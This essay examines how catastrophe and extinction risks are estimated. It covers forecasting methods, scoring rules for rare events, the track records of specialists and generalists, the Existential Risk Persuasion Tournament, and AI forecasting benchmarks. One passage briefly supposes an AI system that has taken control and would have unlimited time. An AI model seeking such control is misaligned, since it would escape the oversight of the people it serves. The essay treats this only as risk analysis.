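Nobody can show a record of accurate estimates for catastrophes. A forecaster can show her scores on elections, and a virologist may be able to show how well she predicts experiments. But no event in their lifetimes has killed a tenth of humanity, so neither can show that she would have predicted one. Sceptics conclude that officials shouldn't rely on either of them for the probability of such an event.

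### Ten ways to get a number

Tonn and Stiefel (2013) wrote that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods that researchers had used or could use. They asked how well each method uses the little evidence there is (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could apply it, and whether the results are useful for policy. These are their ratings for six of the ten:

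| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Plain survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by reliability | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
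| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |

No method did well on everything. The poor ratings for weighted opinions are a problem for both groups, because that category includes Cooke's test questions for specialists and the Good Judgment Project's ranking of forecasters. Beard and colleagues object that there is no obvious way to tell how success at short-range questions relates to success at long-range ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy did not even predict people's views on long-range risk.

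About 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

Experts can also disagree when they use the same model. Some virologists alter flu viruses in the laboratory to learn what would make them spread more easily. One way to estimate the chance that this work starts a pandemic is to multiply the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection gets past the laboratory's safeguards. Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on such research, used this model, and so did Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does the research. According to Beard and colleagues, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. All three knew the subject well, so the gap can't be explained by outsiders misunderstanding it.

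### Three ways to persuade a doubter

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

A forecaster can start from a base rate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed counting animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

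A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how rare large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. There is no comparable theory of how governments and companies will handle AI.

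Forecasters who cannot justify their probabilities can only ask people to trust their judgement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold spread, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as research and think forecasts of AI milestones with clear outcomes can help governments. They object to restricting people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can explain to those harmed by the restrictions, such as companies that depend on freely downloadable models.

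This is persuasive as an argument about legitimacy, but their claim that the estimates are probably too high is weaker. They list reasons for overestimation, including self-selection among the people who study AI's risks, but set aside the reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That principle is political and gives no evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low. They also say that if people must trust somebody's numbers, it should be the superforecasters', which is hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody has shown any skill at making such estimates.

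### Scoring a forecast of 1 in 1,000

Return to the disaster to which one forecaster gives a 1% chance and another 0.1%. Their Brier scores depend on what happens:

| Outcome | Score for 1% | Score for 0.1% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 in favour of 0.1% |
| Disaster | 0.9801 | 0.998001 | 0.017901 in favour of 1% |

If one forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% per case and another puts it at 1%, a single disaster affects the gap between their Brier scores as much as about 181 cases without one. Over a long series, the 0.1% forecaster therefore scores better unless disasters happen in more than 0.55% of cases. She would be ahead after 100 cases without a disaster, but that would be weak evidence that her forecast is more accurate, because there would be a 37% chance of seeing no disaster in 100 cases even if the true chance were 1%.

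MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains how to separate luck from skill when two people forecast the same events. If one forecaster is exactly right, her average lead per case is the square of the difference between the forecasts, here 0.009² = 0.000081. Luck makes the observed average vary around that figure, and the variation shrinks as cases accumulate. If the lead has to be twice the standard deviation, which rules out luck with roughly 98% confidence, the number of cases is

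N = 16p(1 − p) / (q₁ − q₂)²

where p is the true probability and q₁ and q₂ are the two forecasts. If 0.1% is right, N is about 200. If 1% is right, it is about 2,000. The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If each case is a five-year period in the history of one danger, 2,000 of them would take 10,000 years.

Earthquake scientists deal with equally small probabilities but have far more cases, because they divide a region into thousands of small cells and forecast each one. Even so, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, recommend a method in which one possible result is that there are too few data to prefer either forecast. They also point out a weakness of the Brier score. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who calls the event impossible will score better on average than one who says 0.3%. The main alternative,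 the logarithmic score, uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who calls an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it occurs. Using it in the example above would still require several hundred to about 1,100 cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score.

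Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may have better luck with the events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a true chance below 1%. So a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks can in principle be detected in a field with plenty of rare events to forecast, but global catastrophes will never provide 1,000 cases.

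Ordinary tournament rankings don't show who forecasts rare events well, because rare events barely affect them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess at the coin tosses scores 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses scores about 0.10 and ranks higher.

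### Planning without the odds

Sceptics don't propose ignoring these dangers. They would have officials compare scenarios, look for weak points, and strengthen defences that help whatever the odds.

RAND researchers tried the first of these in 2025, asking how AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they found that AI was unlikely to do so on its own at present, but could still cause great destruction if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. An official can act on these conditions without a probability, for instance by keeping AI systems away from power grid controls.

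Scenarios still depend on the judgement of the people who write them. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI system which had already taken control would have unlimited time, so it wouldn't need a quick way to kill everyone. The word "unlikely" also expresses a probability, but less precisely than a number does.

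Looking for weak points is more reliable than estimating probabilities. Nuclear plants could fix their check valves while experts still argued about the total risk of a core melt. Counting near misses also helps. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is then a 67% chance of a century without a hit, and someone who counts only hits would probably underestimate the danger. Records of asteroids that passed close by would give a better idea of it.

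Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk from AI is negligible. Cleaner indoor air, for example, prevents ordinary flu, and spare transformers help restore power after storms as well as cyberattacks. One of their readers replied that the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. The reader added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

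This kind of planning mostly needs people who know how things work and how they break. The engineer who runs a water plant knows which pump has no spare, and her calibration hardly matters. But specialists can be too quick to call something impossible. Beard and colleagues recount that in 2018 the risk researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they doubted that it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what properties such a disease would need. After that, they gave useful estimates and broadly agreed with each other. One still thought it impossible, trusting public health authorities always to respond well enough. Manheim, who wasn't a specialist in the field, had to draw this assumption out.

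*Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes a similar division of work but still relies on numerical estimates. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs, and decision-makers combine the results. It recommends keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, presumably because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story will find it easy to believe.

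### Replies to the sceptics

Beard and colleagues criticise the published numbers but don't want to give up on numbers altogether. They argue that setting priorities between dangers requires some estimate of how large each one is. Measures against different dangers, such as cleaner air and spare transformers, compete for the same budget. In AI policy, Jackson and colleagues likewise find scenario studies without probabilities hard to use for ranking safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is difficult to design targeted defences without knowing which risks are most likely.

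Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He pointed out that the methods with the best results were also the hardest to use, as the table above shows. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020) that rigour takes effort, but thought the field could easily improve on both rigour and ease of use. Baum also argued that a number matters only when it would change a decision, and that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number itself. If a measure reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, for example, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. But few measures have no drawbacks, so this argument resolves fewer hard cases than it first seems to.

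Another reply is that officials can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. On cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.02%. An official who rejects the safeguard as a waste of money is acting as though the chance is lower. A researcher who commented on Gary Marcus's newsletter therefore suggests working out the threshold for a decision before asking about the risk.

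This reply works for ordinary disasters but fails when the stakes are extreme. If the same safeguard would halve the chance of human extinction, and each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, it is worth buying at any yearly chance above about 1 in 4 billion. Nobody can say whether a risk is above or below that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God.

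Between these extremes, a rough range is often enough. If a panel puts the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster between 0.1% and 1%, the whole range is above 0.02%, so the official can buy the safeguard without settling the tenfold disagreement. If the range runs from 0.001% to 1%, better information could change her decision. The hundredfold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on extinction from an engineered pathogen might not affect the decision to fund a cheap vaccine programme, but it might matter a great deal in deciding whether to ban a whole line of research.

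A probability range should reflect the analyst's actual uncertainty and be calculated correctly. Suppose an analyst multiplies the probabilities of three steps, each uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Multiplying the extremes gives a result that is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. Beard and colleagues warn that this overstates the uncertainty, since three extreme errors in the same direction are unlikely. If the errors are independent, the factor is closer to 54. If one person's optimism affected all three estimates, 1,000 may be about right.

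The sceptics' argument damages forecasters most, because their main qualification is a record of good scores on other kinds of question. A specialist's probability of extinction is no better supported. But other laboratories can check a specialist's claim that most attempts fail at a particular stage, and the claim is useful to anyone who wants to make that stage harder, whatever the chance of extinction. Forecasters can still be tested on questions that resolve soon, such as when an AI model will match trained virologists on a laboratory test.

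## Who has forecast better when the answer became known

As sceptics point out, nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. But specialists and generalists have answered the same questions about smaller events, and some of the outcomes are now known. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* found hardly any difference in accuracy between specialists and well-informed outsiders on questions that resolved within about five years. He also asked a few questions about the more distant future, and the 25-year forecasts resolved in 2022.

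### Bombs and borders

In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely it was that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same kind of question, along with 40 questions about borders that might move through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues published the scores after the 25 years had passed.

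Four of the 13 forecasters and 11 of the 34 counted as specialists on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 34 counted as specialists on borders. Forecasters classified themselves, though in 1997 Tetlock told them to claim a specialism only if they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. The rest were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and chose from a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Someone who thought a country had a 3% chance of going nuclear had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros.

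India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. On the nuclear questions, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057, where lower is better. A rule that always forecast no change would have scored 0.08. On the border questions, the specialists scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than the no-change rule, which scored 0.15.

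The nuclear specialists were better than the generalists at telling countries apart. Their 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% for those that didn't, while the generalists' averaged 52% and 13%. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, so calibration doesn't explain the specialists' lead.

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentaries on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used the area under the curve to measure how well forecasters distinguished countries that went nuclear from those that did not. The curve plots the rate of real cases caught against the rate of false alarms at every threshold for acting on a forecast. If an official had acted on every forecast of at least 30%, 82% of the specialists' five-year forecasts about a country that went nuclear would have triggered action, as would 4%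 of their forecasts about the others. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms.

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about something that happened was higher than a randomly chosen forecast about something that didn't, with a tie counting as half. If a forecaster gives 70% and 30% to two countries that acquire nuclear weapons, and 50%, 10%, 10% and 0% to four that don't, she has seven of the eight pairs in the right order, so her area is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Halving all her numbers would leave the area unchanged, so the measure shows whether people can sort likely cases from unlikely ones, but not whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

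The nuclear specialists' area under the ROC curve was 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. At 25 years, the specialists therefore ranked about 3 in 100 pairs of cases in the wrong order, and the generalists about 11. On borders, the area fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for both specialists and generalists.

The forecasts for individual countries suggest why the gap widened. These are the average 25-year estimates for some of them:

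| Country | Specialists | Generalists | First declared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | 1998 |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | 2006 |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | 1998 |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | None |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | None |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | None |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | None |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | None |

Etel Solingen, a political scientist who wrote one of the commentaries, suspects that the generalists reasoned as most scholars of world politics did at the time. On that view, states can rely only on themselves, so any state with a dangerous neighbour and enough money and skill will eventually want its own nuclear bomb. This assumption hardly harms a five-year forecast, but over 25 years it makes Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia look like real candidates. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the specialists for six of the eight states that fit this description but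 did not acquire a bomb. Solingen thinks good forecasts also had to allow for domestic politics, sanctions and the threat of military force, all of which hold states back.

Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, adds that the subject is so technical that even well-informed outsiders can miss important things, and that outsiders think a bomb is easier to build than it is. When the generalists put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the specialists. The specialists exaggerated the risk less than the generalists did, even though they had a career incentive to exaggerate it.

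The widening of the gap is weaker evidence than it appears. Pakistan, after 1997, was the only candidate to go nuclear within five years of being on the list, so the 82% must mean that nine of the 11 specialists gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance. Even the 25-year figures depend on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose easy questions from a calm period of history, and that one more nuclear state in the wrong place could change the results. The specialists' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had built a bomb, but shrunk if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed.

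Some of the specialists knew what to look for. One wrote in 1997 that "India and Pakistan are on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006, nine years after the forecast.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the generalists put it at 13% and 18%. No one used a weapon, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the generalists would have scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.73 against the specialists' 0.85. One 25-year period without nuclear use can't show which group understood the risk better. Both groups put the chance at about 30% within 50 years and about 40% within 100.

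### Thirty-eight questions from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a more recent comparison, with superforecasters as the generalists. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. These 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) summarises the scores.

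Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary), a gap small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

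Equal accuracy overall hides a large difference on AI. The tournament asked about scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). It also asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The two groups had given these probabilities to what happened:

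| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group expected such fast progress, but the specialists gave it about two and a half times the probability that the generalists did. All four outcomes probably had the same cause, which is that language models in general improved much faster than people expected. If so, they should count as one piece of evidence, which favours the specialists' view by something like 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' figures for the four outcomes (about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7) would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the outcomes were independent.

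The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines that pull carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists forecast faster progress than the superforecasters did. They may have had better information about AI and worse luck with hydrogen. Or people who choose to work on a technology may tend to believe in it, in which case their forecasts would look accurate whenever it advanced quickly. The 38 questions can't show which explanation is right.

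Two very simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual in either group. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and these rules do well on such questions. Tetlock's nuclear list was different because it included a few real changes among many countries that stayed the same, and the no-change rule missed every change.

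The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical participant's. That gain was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Averaging also improved the forecasts in Tetlock's long-range data, most of all at 25 years. An official who can fund only one improvement should probably ask more people, whether specialists or generalists.

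The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. They sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's forecasts of risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero, so the early scores give almost no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction. More questions will be answered in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

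### The first year of COVID-19

Neither study involved a catastrophe, but researchers did record early forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. For each of four measures of the pandemic's impact by the end of the year, participants gave a best guess and a range they were 75% sure would contain the true figure.

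Well-calibrated people's ranges would have contained the true value about 75% of the time. The experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the public's 12%. Among the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test, the figure was only 16%, so the experts' advantage seems to have come mostly from knowledge of the field rather than skill with numbers. The experts still badly underestimated how large the pandemic would become.

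The comparison was with the public, whom many generalist forecasters would also have beaten. It covers a single pandemic, and anyone who expected too mild a course would have missed several of the four figures at once.

A study from the following winter comes closer to testing forecasters. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) tested weekly forecasts from a crowd of researchers and volunteers against the combined forecasts of a set of computer models. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's error was 11% lower than the models' for cases and 26% higher for deaths. A likely reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly steady delay, so a model can calculate most of them from past infections. New cases depend on what people and governments do next, which human judgement predicts better. The crowd was also overconfident, giving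 ranges that were too narrow even for cases.

### Machines as generalists

In the past two years, these contests have begun to include language models, generalist forecasters that use news and base rates to produce probabilities on any subject. The best systems built on them are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-range questions.

The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Each round has 500 questions, half generated automatically from data series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and half taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round in July 2024, and the institute compares every AI system with them, adjusting for question difficulty. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that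 the superforecasters still led clearly, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model.

Nine months later, in July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on the questions from markets. The institute noted that its human forecasts were two years old and that the results fit a tie better than an AI win.

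Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the 2024 round had worked mostly alone and updated very little, whereas they usually work in teams and revise often. Many of the questions rewarded looking up data more than judgement. Good Judgment also suspected the models of copying market prices, because the benchmark shows each forecaster the current price and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

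*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 of the benchmark's forecasts, tests the copying objection, which is the most serious. On the benchmark's index, someone who always answers 50% scores 50, and someone who repeats the price that the benchmark displayed scores about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to showing a real advantage over it, and even their leads aren't conclusive after allowing for the number of entries tested.

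Dominus also compared the institute's own simple models with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without it, barely better than a coin flip, and 68.1 with it. Those models had no search tools, so the comparison is weak evidence about the leading systems. But it means much of the score on market questions reflects what the crowd had already worked out. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned the market in their reasons. So the tie is real, but on these questions both sides improved only slightly on the market.

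Contests with fresh human forecasts give nearly the same result. Metaculus pits a team of professional forecasters against a team of the best bots on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reported that the professionals had won every comparison Metaculus had published. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) put the bots' deficit per question at 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and 0.26 that summer, when it was far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time and other AIs came second and fifth.

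In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI drew level less than five months later. Superforecasters are the specialists on questions about forecasting, so the specialists were again closest, though they too expected the change later than it came. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them expected an early date because they thought the benchmark's design favoured machines, not because they thought machines would forecast better.

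AI systems' strength is the amount of research they can do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) says that a model does in half an hour what would take its writer, who works with an AI forecasting company, a week. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Specialists used to have the advantage over generalists of knowing where to look and being able to read what was there, and AI research removes part of that advantage. It doesn't show that a model can weigh what it reads as well as a proliferation specialist can, and no AI system has a 25-year record to check.

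Almost all of these contests use simple questions about whether something will happen. Poast argues that officials usually need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else does. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. People have called the forecast a failure, even though NATO didn't dissolve. An official considering sanctions on Iran would want to know how far they'd change the chance of an Iranian bomb. Alexander (2026) thinks that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions and, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because they count only if the condition comes about.

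### Where knowledge of the field paid off

Daniel Treisman, another political scientist who commented on Tetlock's long-range study, offers the best account of why specialists forecast better than generalists on some questions but not others. He thinks expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for someone to learn them, but not so regular that everyone already knows them. Anybody can forecast that Norway won't build a bomb. Borders change for so many local reasons that general knowledge of secession helps little, and, as Tetlock and colleagues remark, hardly anyone is an expert on separatists in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain all at once. The spread of nuclear weapons falls in between, because a state needs certain materials, skills and motives, and a specialist can check for them.

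The other results fit reasonably well. An epidemic follows rules that epidemiologists know and most of the public don't, and the experts' ranges in April 2020 were much better than the public's. Researchers in 2022 could see how steadily language models improved as companies trained them on more data with more computing power. An outsider who looked at past benchmark scores might have thought the improvement was temporary. The price of hydrogen depends on subsidies, electricity prices and how fast companies build factories, and knowing the chemistry doesn't help much in predicting those.

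Such explanations are easy to find once the answers are known, though. If the specialists had done badly on AI and well on hydrogen, one could have said that AI progress is erratic and that engineers understand costs. Treisman's idea will be more useful when somebody uses it to predict the subjects on which specialists will forecast better. For a catastrophe, it would probably have to be applied to each step separately. A specialist can learn the regular causes of a pathogen's spread through a city, but whether a particular group decides to release one is closer to a border dispute, where Tetlock's specialists had no advantage.

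Tetlock and colleagues suggest an experiment that would also show how much of a specialist's advantage can be passed on. They think a few questions may capture most of what the proliferation experts knew:

- Does the state have an active weapons programme?
- Does it believe that its survival is under threat?
- Could alliances or treaties reassure it?
- Could sanctions, military strikes or economic help make it give the programme up?

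A state is a serious risk if the answers to the checklist's first two questions are yes and the answers to the last two are no. Researchers could give the checklist to one group of generalists but not another, and compare both groups with specialists in a new round of 25-year forecasts. If the checklist closed most of the gap between generalists and specialists, officials would need specialists to write the questions but could leave the forecasting to whoever was cheapest and best calibrated.

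## Why the two groups disagree about catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the early scores from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament don't show whose extinction forecasts to trust. The alternative is to find out why the two groups disagreed and judge whether either had a good reason.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of whom worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its tables contain answers from 88 superforecasters.

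Participants first forecast alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with a specialist team, and the members argued and forecast again. Everyone could then read another team's arguments before giving a final forecast. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

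The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to award prizes in 2022, so they paid for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts and, for dates after 2030, used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. If she expected the superforecasters' median to be 1% and it turned out to be 1.2%, she scored well, even if her own forecast was 20%. People who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting the distant future.

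A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% |
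| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 3% | 0.8% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 0.85% | 1% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0018% |

The figures for any cause come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover all the experts. In the other rows, "specialists" means people who worked on the danger in that row: about 30 on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and 7 on biology.

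### Which step they disagree about

Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. The estimate is rough because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

| Danger | Gap on catastrophe | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction: specialists | The same: superforecasters | Gap on the later stage |
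|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.6 times | 25% | 18% | 1.4 times |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 times | 7% | 1.9% | 3.7 times |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.8 times | 33% | 1.3% | 27 times |

On AI, the groups disagreed mostly about whether there would be a catastrophe. On nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, they disagreed more about whether the survivors would die out too. A biologist's training helps much less with this second question, so she is a generalist on the question that accounts for most of the hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens.

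The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* names nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, as a major source of disagreement about extinction. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Those with low estimates also pointed out that a war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare remote islands. The groups nearly agreed on the chance that a single nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030. Specialists put it at 4.5% and superforecasters at 4%, though only four nuclear specialists answered.

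### Who took part

The best-known explanation for the gap is how the experts were recruited. The organisers advertised on the effective altruism movement's forum and contacted organisations that work on existential risk, as well as university departments and laboratories. The experts were more than four times as likely as the superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup.

The biology specialists were a particularly limited sample. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* lists eight graduate students among the 14, along with four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor. Only one specialized in synthetic biology. In reply to a reader, Williams and the institute's team said they expected the sample to be more worried than the people at a large health security conference. Only seven of the 14 answered the final survey, so the group's 1% estimate of the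 chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen is the median of seven answers.

The groups' estimates of total risk are also hard to reconcile with their forecasts for specific pathways. The specialists gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 4%. But the specialists' median forecast for biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero by states and zero by anyone else, while the superforecasters expected about 0.15 and 0.04. The specialists also expected slightly fewer laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people. The institute suggests that one or both groups did not connect their totals to the pathways, or that specialists had in mind a pathway the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Some specialists may also have expected the danger to arrive after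 2050.

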